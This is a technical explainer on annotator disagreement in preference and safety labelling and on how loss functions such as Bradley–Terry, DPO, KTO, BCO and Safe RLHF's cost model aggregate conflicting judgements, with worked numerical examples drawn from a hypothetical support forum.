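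No single fact about the crowdworkers' backgrounds explained much of the variation in their labels, but some combinations explained more. People who regularly post in online discussions reacted more strongly to inappropriate comments than people who only read the discussions. Annotators also differed over commenters who correct other people's behaviour, whom some seemed to find helpful and others intrusive. Vecchi and colleagues tested many combinations, so a few of these results could be due to chance. Without repeat labels, we also can't tell how much of the unexplained variation reflects settled opinion.

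### Groups found after the fact

Often nobody knows in advance what divides the annotators, so the developer has to look for those who repeatedly take the same side. But anyone who searches for groups will find some, even when the disagreements are pure noise.

Suppose ten people label replies A, B and C by tossing coins, and we then sort the people into two groups by their label for A. Everyone within a group agrees on A because we grouped them that way. On B and C, any two people agree half the time. Averaged over all three replies, agreement is about 67% within the groups and 33% between them, which looks like a real division.

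We can fix this by forming the groups on some items and testing them on others. On B and C alone, the coin-tossers agree 50% of the time both within and between groups, so the division disappears. The support forum camps remain divided under the same test. When we sort the ten annotators by their answer on A, they agree on B and C 100% of the time within groups and 0% between groups in version 1. In version 2, they agree 100% of the time within groups and 50% between them, because everyone accepts B.

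A real project needs far more than three items, and can repeat the test with different halves of the data. Testing a model on the labels it was trained on can make it look more accurate than it is. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict each Jigsaw annotator's labels from those of people with similar patterns, and it was wrong on 16.3% of the labels it had trained on and 22.2% of those they had held back. They had reasons to use the first figure when estimating slips, but a developer testing whether groups are real should use the second.

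Even if annotator groups still predict labels on new items, they may not reflect a dispute over values. One group may be stricter than the other though both would rank the comments in the same order, which pairwise comparisons would reveal. A group may also share a misunderstanding of the task, which would affect its labels on new items as reliably as a conviction would. Testing whether the groups exist in the wider community requires new annotators, not just new items.

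### A formal test for one shared standard

Cultural consensus theory, which A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced in 1986, tests whether a group's answers fit a single standard. It treats them like answers to an exam with no answer key. The model estimates the key together with each person's competence, meaning how reliably they know the right answers. It gives more weight to people who agree more with the consensus.

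In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, person i knows the community's answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise guesses. If guesses are equally likely to be yes or no, and two people agree on a share P of the items, then on average

2P − 1 = D₁D₂

People with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 should therefore agree on 70% of items. Competence lies between 0 and 1, so the product of two people's competences can't be negative, and they shouldn't consistently disagree more than half the time.

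Annotators from different camps in the example break this rule. They never agree in version 1, which gives −1, and they agree on one reply in three in version 2, which gives −0.33. Over a large enough set of items, values like these would rule out a single standard. Careless annotators would produce values close to zero with everyone. The test can therefore distinguish guessing from a two-sided dispute when alpha can't.

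Researchers usually run a factor analysis on the table of pairwise agreement. They check that one factor explains most of the pattern and that all the competences are positive. In version 1, one factor explains the table perfectly, but only by giving the six a competence of 1 and the four a competence of −1. Someone who checked only the first condition would wrongly conclude that the forum had a single standard.

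Other models that assume one truth have a similar weakness. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a method for evaluating AI systems, estimates how often each annotator gives each label at each true level of correctness, which lets it separate strict, lenient and random annotators. A model like this could fit version 1's labels almost perfectly by treating the four as people who always report the opposite of the truth. Some later versions of cultural consensus theory allow more than one standard. A developer can fit one model with one standard and another with two, then check which better predicts labels not used to fit either one.

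In *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities*, Gürkan and Suchow (2022) applied the theory to r/truerateme, a subreddit where members rate the attractiveness of faces on a fixed scale and moderators warn people whose ratings are too high or too low. They added votes, moderators' warnings and learning from experience to the model, and fitted it to 173,331 ratings. More experienced members gave ratings closer to the consensus. Moderators warned people about at most an estimated 17% of the ratings that were far off.

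Gürkan and Suchow chose the subreddit because its strict enforcement made a consensus likely, and they used a version of the model that assumes one, so their study doesn't test whether the subreddit had a single standard. They also note that they can't tell whether members learned the standard or those who didn't share it left. If dissenters leave, the remaining members will look more united than the people who originally joined.

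### Asking for reasons, and inferring them

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of preferences between chatbot replies. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each reply, and the researchers converted the ratings into preferences. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if people preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some people strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other.

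The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
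| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because no row counts annotators who clicked the wrong button or didn't read carefully. If someone did that on a pair with one long reply and one short one, the disagreement could be counted under length. The last row counts the chatbots' mistakes, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently. The study does show that most of these pairs contained something people could reasonably disagree about.

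The categories are also outsiders' interpretations. Three of the researchers agreed fairly well when they classified the same pairs (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2), but researchers can agree and still misjudge the annotators. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found low agreement (alpha was 0.30) between linguists' reasons for disagreements about sentence meaning and reasons drawn from the annotators' own explanations. In about 13% of items, people gave the same label for different reasons, so annotators can have a dispute even when their labels match.

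An ordinary reward model's scores don't reliably identify disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether several models that give each reply a single score would score two replies similarly when people were divided. The AUC for picking out strongly diverging pairs was 0.40 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Models that predict a range of opinions did better, but the best reached only 0.65.

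Asking annotators for reasons takes time, and people can't always report accurately how they reached a decision. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead infer each annotator's rules from their labels. They first record which concepts appear in a conversation, such as "the model changes the subject". For each annotator, they then fit a short set of rules that predicts an "unsafe" label from the concepts present. They compare these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

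Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some annotators labelled conversations unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. This kind of shared mistake could go undetected by both repeat labelling and a test on held-out items. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy had left unclear. Annotators' rules also differed between demographic groups, which the researchers interpret as a difference in values.

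Most of the checks on the method used language models as annotators. When Oesterling and colleagues told one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the inferred rules reflected the difference. On a set of answers about drugs and weapons, the rules predicted five language models' labels with 71% to 83% accuracy. People may be harder to predict, and with only 350 conversations per person, some rules could fit by chance. A developer can test a rule by removing the relevant concept from a conversation and checking whether the annotator's label changes, as the researchers did with the language models. Even a correct rule doesn't explain why people object to the concept.

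### Whether clearer instructions remove the split

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as disagreement that people can generally resolve by fixing mistakes or clarifying the task, and signal as disagreement that comes from personal beliefs and experience. This suggests an experiment in which the developer rewrites the instructions, randomly gives half of a new set of annotators the old version and the rest the new one, and compares how often annotators disagree within each group.

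Clarification has mixed effects on agreement. In the Multimodal RewardBench project, annotators agreed more often after the researchers told them to focus on major errors. But Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving people a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement. The causes of disagreement can also overlap. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that groups may read the same ambiguous text differently.

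Higher agreement doesn't prove that the original split was a mistake. If the support forum's annotators were told to reject all unrequested advice, they would agree, but only because they would be applying a rule instead of judging what members accept. The four would still think that A offers no help.

Clarifications for this test should therefore explain the task without settling the disputed point. Telling annotators to judge the reply and not the post, or showing them the rest of the thread, would correct a misunderstanding and leave them free to disagree. Telling them whether a good reply contains advice would settle the disputed point for them. Oesterling and colleagues warn that explaining a task is often hard to separate from settling a dispute, because making a vague policy precise can mean choosing whose values it follows.

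## Training on unpaired labels and training on pairs

After collecting judgements and working out what the disagreements mean, a developer can train a model on the judgements. The right loss function depends on the format of the data and on whether the model will judge comments or write them.

### Models that judge content

The simplest case is a classifier that flags comments for moderators, trained with log loss to predict whether each comment is acceptable. The labels fix the zero point of its scores as well as their order. If every score were 2 points too high, the classifier would overestimate the probability that comments annotators rejected were acceptable, and the loss would rise.

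The developer still has to choose the probability at which to remove a comment. If moderators think that removing an acceptable comment is four times as bad as leaving up an unacceptable one, the model should remove a comment only when the chance that it is unacceptable exceeds 80%.

The predicted probability of removal is only right if the training data had the same proportion of removed comments as the forum. Researchers often train on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, although Reddit moderators remove only about 5%. If a model trained this way predicts a 90% chance of removal, the odds are 9 to 1 in the balanced data. Correcting for the forum's removal rate multiplies those odds by 5/95, which gives 0.47 to 1, or a 32% chance. Giving the rare class a larger weight in the loss has the same effect as balancing the data, so it needs the same correction.

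A reward model trained on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss needs more than a correction, because comparisons don't determine the zero point of its scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions predict exactly the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose annotators rank three replies to each of two posts. They would accept all three replies to the first post but only the best reply to the second. The two rankings have the same form, so a model trained on them may give the replies scores of 3, 2 and 1 both times, and no single cut-off is right for both posts. Some developers shift the scores so that they average zero for each prompt. A cut-off at zero would then reject the below-average replies to every post, however good they were.

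To use a reward model for removals, the developer therefore needs some binary labels as well. One way is to have annotators label a sample of replies that the model has already scored, then fit

P(acceptable) = σ(ar + b)

where r is the reward model's score. If the fit gives a = 1.5 and b = −3, a reply with a score of 2 has a 50% chance of being acceptable, and one with a score of 3.5 has a chance of about 90%. This works only as far as scores mean the same thing across posts. A single network scores all of them, so they may be roughly comparable, but nothing in the pairwise loss guarantees it. The sample should cover different kinds of post, so that the developer can check.

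### From Bradley–Terry to DPO

A language model that writes needs a different kind of training, because its output is a reply and not a score. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model writes reply y to prompt x, and let π_ref(y|x) be the same probability for the reference model. The usual aim is to make the average reward high while keeping the model close to the reference model:

average of r(x, y) − β × average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

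Both averages are over replies that the model itself writes. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Developers can pursue this aim with reinforcement learning, using a reward model's scores. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, list its high computing cost and instability among the reasons for looking for an alternative. DPO avoids it by working backwards from the solution, which has a known form:

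π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. The table applies the formula to made-up rewards for the three support forum replies, as if no other replies were possible.

| Reply | Reference model | Reward | Best model, β = 1 | Best model, β = 0.5 |
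|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 36% | 18% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 59% | 81% |
| C | 20% | −1 | 5% | 1% |

Halving β lets the model move further towards the reply with the highest reward.

The next step is to solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible reply, which is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes the DPO loss:

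−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

A quantity often called the implicit reward replaces the reward model. It equals β times the log ratio of a response's probability under the model to its probability under the reference model.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the ratio for the preferred reply must be about 3.5 billion times the ratio for the rejected one to predict the annotator's choice with 90% confidence. Small changes per token can produce this difference, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or word fragments that the model writes one at a time. If both replies have 200 tokens, it is enough to make each token about 5% more likely in the preferred reply and about 5% less likely in the rejected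 one.

Pairs that the model orders wrongly have the most influence on each training step. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In community data, people normally wrote the replies, not the reference model. For such data, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the model to imitate the preferred replies, then using the result as the reference model.

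Like the reward model's loss, DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the two replies in a pair. If training made both replies ten times less likely, the loss would not change, and the lost probability would go to replies that nobody had judged. An implicit reward of zero means that the model is as likely to write a reply as it was before training. It does not show whether the community accepts the reply.

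### The KTO loss

KTO uses one labelled reply at a time, so it needs something other than a rejected reply to compare it with. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, become less sensitive to further changes as they move away from it, and usually feel losses more than gains. The KTO loss for one reply is

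- λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if the label is desirable
- λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] if the label is undesirable

The first term, r, is the log ratio log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if less likely. β appears separately, whereas DPO includes it in the implicit reward.

The second term, z₀, is the reference point. In theory it is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, which measures how much more likely the model's own replies have become on average. If the model raised the probability of desirable replies by making all sorts of text more likely, z₀ would rise too and the loss would not fall. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes the desirable replies.

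Measuring z₀ exactly would require the model to write new replies throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it by mismatching the prompts and replies in the current small batch, so that prompt 1 goes with reply 2, prompt 2 with reply 3, and the last prompt with reply 1. In a batch from the support forum, the post about losing a job might get a reply about rent. The estimate is the average log ratio of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative. For example, log ratios of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5 would give an estimate of 0.3.

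Annotators chose many of the replies in the correct pairs as especially good or bad examples, so those pairs have unusually large log ratios. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore avoid them, and acknowledge that their estimate is biased. Every example in the batch shares the same z₀, which the gradient calculation treats as a constant.

The third part, the value function, is a logistic function, which levels off for large gains and losses. Kahneman and Tversky's formula raised the gain or loss to a power, which caused numerical problems in training. With β at 0.1, a log ratio of 5 and a z₀ of 1, the logistic function gives σ(0.4), or 0.60. The loss, before weighting, is 0.40 if the reply is desirable and 0.60 if it is undesirable.

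This levelling off, or saturation, is the main practical difference from log loss. The table shows how strongly one desirable example influences a training step, depending on how far training has moved it from the reference point.

| β(r − z₀) | Influence under KTO | Influence under log loss |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

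With both losses, an example stops changing the model once the model has clearly learned it. With KTO alone, examples that the model has got badly wrong also stop changing it. This helps when the label is a mistake, such as a removal by a faulty word filter, but hurts when the label is right and the example is hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the model may then learn too little, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

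Every log ratio starts at zero, so every example influences training at first. An example loses influence only when training on other examples pushes its log ratio far in the wrong direction. In a forum where most replies containing insults are undesirable, this could happen to the few that members accept as friendly teasing. A local exception to a general norm may therefore be hard to learn with KTO, although when β is 0.1, a log ratio has to fall about 40 below z₀ to reach the first row of the table.

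The value function comes from experiments with monetary gambles, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say it almost certainly differs from how people judge text. The psychology is therefore better seen as the inspiration for the loss than as a reason to trust it.

### Weights for unequal classes

The last two terms, λ_D and λ_U, are the weights for desirable and undesirable examples. Both are 1 by default, which suits data with similar numbers of each. For other data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

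1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With 1 desirable example for every 10 undesirable ones, a λ_U of 1 requires a λ_D between 10 and 15. The desirable examples then have between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as the undesirable ones.

They found this range by trial and error, mostly on tests that reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. They suggest that undesirable examples may need more total weight than desirable ones for tasks such as preventing toxicity.

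Moderation records usually have the opposite imbalance. If moderators remove 5% of comments, there are 19 desirable examples for each undesirable one. The rule then gives a λ_U between about 13 and 19 when λ_D is 1, and a developer mainly worried about unacceptable replies might go above 19. With weights this large, a single mistaken removal would count as much as a dozen or more surviving comments.

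The weights are easy to apply the wrong way round. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained KTO on data in which 39% of the labels were desirable. Their appendix gives a weight of 1.58 to the undesirable examples, which were already the majority. This would give the undesirable examples about 2.5 times the total weight of the desirable ones. Applying the 1.58 to the desirable examples instead would have balanced the two almost exactly. The appendix may contain an error, but if it describes what they ran, their comparison on that dataset was unfair to KTO.

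### Binary Classifier Optimization

The same paper proposes a more conventional way to train a writing model on binary labels. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) treats the language model as a classifier whose score is the implicit reward, r = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and applies log loss:

- −log σ(r − δ) if the label is desirable
- −log σ(δ − r) if the label is undesirable

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) names KTO and BCO as the two representative methods for this kind of data.

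In BCO, δ replaces KTO's z₀. It is halfway between the average implicit rewards of the desirable and undesirable replies, and BCO updates it gradually during training. Unlike z₀, δ can be negative.

Jung and colleagues show that for a desirable and an undesirable reply to the same prompt, the sum of the two log losses is always greater than the DPO loss, so reducing the sum lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. For example, if the implicit rewards are 3 and 1, the DPO loss is 0.13. With δ at 0, the log losses add up to 1.36, mostly because the undesirable reply has a positive reward. Moving δ to the midpoint, 2, reduces the sum to 0.63, which is much closer to the DPO loss.

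Jung and colleagues acknowledge that reducing an upper bound on the DPO loss does not always reduce the DPO loss itself. Their proof also assumes a pair of replies to each prompt, so when the labels come from unrelated comments, there is no DPO loss to bound. Log loss is still a reasonable choice for such data, but its link to DPO is not evidence that it will work as well.

Jung and colleagues also criticise KTO's reference point, z₀. They argue that the average implicit reward needs to become negative as the model moves away from the reference model, and that KTO hinders this by never letting z₀ fall below zero. In one of their training runs, z₀ dropped to zero early and stayed there. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect this when the model has already learned to imitate the same desirable replies, as it had in that run, and consider it harmless enough to skip estimating z₀.

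The two groups also disagree about saturation. Ethayarajh and colleagues got worse results when they replaced KTO's value function with a logarithmic one, while Jung and colleagues got better results from BCO than from KTO. The learning rate (the size of each training step) may explain some of this difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best with a rate 2 to 10 times that of DPO, but Jung and colleagues used the same rate for every method.

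### Turning pairs into labels

A developer can train KTO or BCO on comparisons by splitting each pair and labelling the preferred reply desirable and the rejected one undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this in their main experiments, though they call the assumption behind it naive. An annotator who prefers one reply may find both acceptable or both unacceptable.

In the support forum example, splitting the 30 comparisons gives 60 labels, 20 for each reply.

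| Reply | Labelled desirable after splitting | True approval, version 1 | True approval, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 100% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The comparisons are the same in both versions, so splitting them produces the same labels. These labels reflect how often a reply won, which depends on what annotators compared it with. Even an annotator whose ranking never changes can produce contradictory labels. Each of the six annotators ranked A over B over C, so B is labeled undesirable when paired with A and desirable when paired with C.

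Real data have the same problem. Splitting the pairs in SHP, which Ethayarajh and colleagues used, labels replies as undesirable even though they had more upvotes than downvotes.

Jung and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of the error from splitting pairs into separate labels. They used HelpSteer2, in which people rated the helpfulness of two replies to each prompt from 0 to 4. For DPO, they made 7,221 pairs by preferring the reply with the higher rating and dropping ties. For KTO and BCO, they labelled each of the same replies desirable if it was rated 4 and undesirable otherwise. Because ties were dropped, no pair can contain two desirable replies. Since 38.65% of the labels were desirable, about 77% of the pairs had one desirable reply and 23% had none. Labelling the preferred reply in every pair desirable would therefore have included roughly 1,600 replies rated below 4.

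The cut-off is a choice about standards, because counting a 3 as desirable would have changed many of the labels even with the same ratings.

Researchers also split preference pairs to imitate unpaired data. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran some experiments with only one reply per prompt, to check that KTO was not benefiting from having both replies to the same prompt. The labels still came from comparisons, so these experiments don't test how well KTO learns from people's judgements of what is acceptable.

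### Turning labels into pairs

A developer can also turn labels into pairs by matching each desirable reply to a prompt with each undesirable reply to the same prompt. Three desirable and two undesirable replies make six pairs. If all the replies to a prompt have the same label, they make no pairs, and their labels go unused.

The two replies in a pair must answer the same prompt, because Z(x) cancels out of the DPO loss only when x is the same for both replies. An acceptable joke about a football match and an unacceptable answer about rent therefore can't form a pair. Most comments in a moderation log have no counterpart with the opposite label, so converting the labels to pairs would discard much of the log.

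Both labels should also come from the same annotator. If a lenient annotator accepts one reply and a strict annotator rejects another, the resulting pair may reflect only the difference in their strictness. The next table applies this rule to the support forum and shows the number of annotators on each side.

| Pair | Actual comparisons | Pairs from version 1 labels | Pairs from version 2 labels |
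|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| A against C | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 |
| B against C | 10 to 0 | None | 6 to 0 |

Each version yields 20 pairs instead of 30. In version 1, the ten missing pairs are the only comparisons on which everyone agreed. In version 2, six of the ten annotators prefer A to B but accept both replies, so their labels produce no pair for A and B. The only pairs for A and B come from the four annotators who reject A, so B beats A every time.

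Everyone accepts B and only six people accept A, so the version 2 result is reasonable as a measure of acceptability but misleading about which reply members like better. Pairs made from labels show which reply is more widely acceptable, so a model trained on them shouldn't be expected to learn which acceptable reply members like best.

### Separate models for rules and preferences

A developer who can collect both unpaired labels and pairwise preferences doesn't need to convert one into the other. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used both to train Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions and can search the internet.

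The researchers wrote 23 rules for a chatbot, such as "Do not offer financial advice". For each rule, people tried to make the chatbot break it, then said whether they had succeeded. The researchers used these answers to train a rule model, a classifier that reads a rule and a conversation and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can handle all 23. A similar model could take a subreddit's rules as input, though it would learn nothing about norms that nobody has written down.

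In a separate task, people chose the best of several replies, and Glaese and colleagues trained a preference model on these choices. Two additions partly address the weaknesses of comparisons. The researchers added a random reply from another conversation to each set, so that the model would learn to give off-topic replies low scores. They also let people report that all the replies were poor, and trained the model to give those replies negative scores. This gives a score of zero some meaning, which comparisons alone can't do.

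To choose among candidate replies, Sparrow combines the two models' outputs:

σ(R − R̄) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

R is the reply's preference score, R̄ is the average preference score, and each p is the probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. The second factor is the geometric mean of these probabilities.

With many rules, a low probability of following one of them lowers that mean only a little. Suppose a reply's preference score is 2 points above average and it has a 99% chance of following each of 22 rules, but only a 10% chance of following the last. Its overall score is 0.79. A reply with a preference score 1 point above average and a 99% chance of following each of the 23 rules gets 0.72, so Sparrow would choose the reply that probably breaks a rule. For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues rescaled the preference score and the average rule score and added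 them, so a high preference score can still make up for a violation. A community with strict rules could instead discard any reply whose lowest rule probability is below some limit, then rank the rest by preference.

The rule model was still useful. When Glaese and colleagues trained the chatbot on preference scores alone, people liked its replies more but could make it break the rules more often. But using both models did not reduce violations of some rules, including those against stereotypes and medical advice. One explanation Glaese and colleagues offer is that many of the people who chose between replies had never worked on the rules task and may have picked replies that broke rules without realising it.

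### One model trained on both formats

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined both formats in a single loss in *Safe RLHF*. They collected safety labels and separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, as in BeaverTails. They trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels together.

Let C₁ be the cost of the more harmful answer in a pair and C₂ the cost of the other. Let s be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss is

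−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two are log losses on the labels, which push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

Suppose both answers are unsafe and have costs of 3 and 1. The pairwise term is 0.13 and the label terms add 0.36, for a total of 0.49. Lowering both costs by 2 leaves the pairwise term unchanged but moves the second answer to −1, on the safe side of zero. The label terms rise to 1.63 and the total to 1.75. Training on the labels therefore ties zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which training on comparisons alone can't do.

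Dai and colleagues show that the label terms also fit the Bradley–Terry model. They imagine a borderline answer with a cost of zero, so that labelling an answer unsafe is the same as judging it more harmful than the borderline one. For a community standard, the borderline answer would be a reply that is only just acceptable.

Asking crowdworkers about helpfulness and harmlessness separately seems to have made the comparisons easier. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

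Reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit. The weight on cost rises when the average is above the limit and falls when it is below. The average can meet the limit even when some answers seriously violate it. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which would satisfy a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues used the average because a limit on every single answer is hard to enforce in training, and they allow for a stricter limit to provide a margin. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the finished model will stay within the limit.

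*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to the pairwise term because it forces the cost model to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. This has little effect on the cut-off, since costs of −3 and −1 are both on the safe side. It matters more for the average, where an especially cautious answer can offset a harmful one. On a support forum using this method, for example, very bland replies might offset a few cruel ones.

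Dai and colleagues also tried dropping the comparisons and using the score from an ordinary safety classifier, trained only on the labels, as the cost. The language model's harmlessness then improved much less, according to GPT-4's judgements. This is probably because labels don't distinguish between unsafe answers, while comparisons also show which ones are less bad, so a model that still writes unsafe answers can learn to make them less unsafe.

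## What each method learns when annotators contradict each other

When annotators contradict each other, no single set of scores can match all their judgments, so the training method has to favour some annotators over others. In the support forum example, training on pairwise comparisons ranks reply B first. Training on binary labels ranks reply A first in version 1 and reply B first in version 2, although the annotators' rankings are the same in both versions.

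### Pairs and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on many people's comparisons ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count, an election method that ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to the other candidates. In the example, reply A wins six of its ten comparisons with B and six of its ten with C, a win rate of 0.6. B wins four of ten against A and all ten against C, a win rate of 0.7. C's win rate is 0.2. B therefore ranks first, although six of the ten annotators prefer A to B.

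Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is as low as possible, each reply's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must put the replies in the same order as the win rates. Fitting the model to the 30 comparisons gives scores of 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, which lead to these predictions:

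| Preference | Annotators | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is off by 18 percentage points, but the two for B average 70%, which is its real win rate. No set of scores fits all three rows. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that in such cases training finds the closest predictions the model can make, measured by KL divergence.

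*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) notes that the same loss follows the majority when there is only a single pair. Trained on A and B alone, the model would score A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so B comes first only because C is included.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count, in that the reply with the highest win rate gets the largest increase in probability relative to the reference model. With β at 0.1, DPO would make B about 21 times more likely relative to A than it was under the reference model. If the reference model wrote A more than 21 times as often as B, the trained model would still write A more often.

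These results assume unlimited data and a model that can score every reply independently. A real network's scores are not independent, because they depend on shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can then rank two replies in the wrong order even when all annotators agree on which is better. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

Contradictions can also arise when annotators answer different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of pairs, and the one trained only on helpfulness did so in 52.4%. For a model trained on both sets,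 with no record of which question each annotator had answered, the figure was 25.1%. A project that asks more than one question should therefore keep the answers to each question separate.

### How the other replies affect the winner

A reply's win rate depends on which replies it is compared with. If C makes up a share c of the replies that the developer draws for comparison, B's win rate exceeds A's by 0.5c − 0.1 (counting a reply against itself as a tie). B therefore comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the replies, however many annotators the developer hires.

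Language models often give the same answer in several wordings, so c may depend on little more than how the developer sampled the replies. B comes first when each reply has one wording, but A comes first when there are three wordings of A, three of B and one of C. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates. Its results depend on how similarity is measured. A measure that treated A and B as near-duplicates because both are sympathetic would give C more influence.

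Shirali and colleagues tested for this sensitivity using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how strongly different groups favoured each answer, then calculated Borda counts for different mixes of answers. Changing the mix altered the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the mix was enough. The comparisons were hypothetical, because the researchers inferred them from survey answers with a standard model of choice.

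They also give an example in which the Borda count ranks a summary that nobody likes much above the others. Of three equally large groups, one strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, though it beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time.

Many projects take a majority vote on each pair before training, which can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent, would also choose A if nothing kept the model close to the reference model.

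Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If three of the six who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall to 0.55 and A would come first. Annotators can manipulate binary labels in the same way. In version 2, five of the six could put A first by rejecting B even though they accept it.

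### Labels and approval shares

Binary labels don't depend on an item's opponents. If a share a of annotators approve of an item with score s, the average log loss is

−a log σ(s) − (1 − a) log(1 − σ(s))

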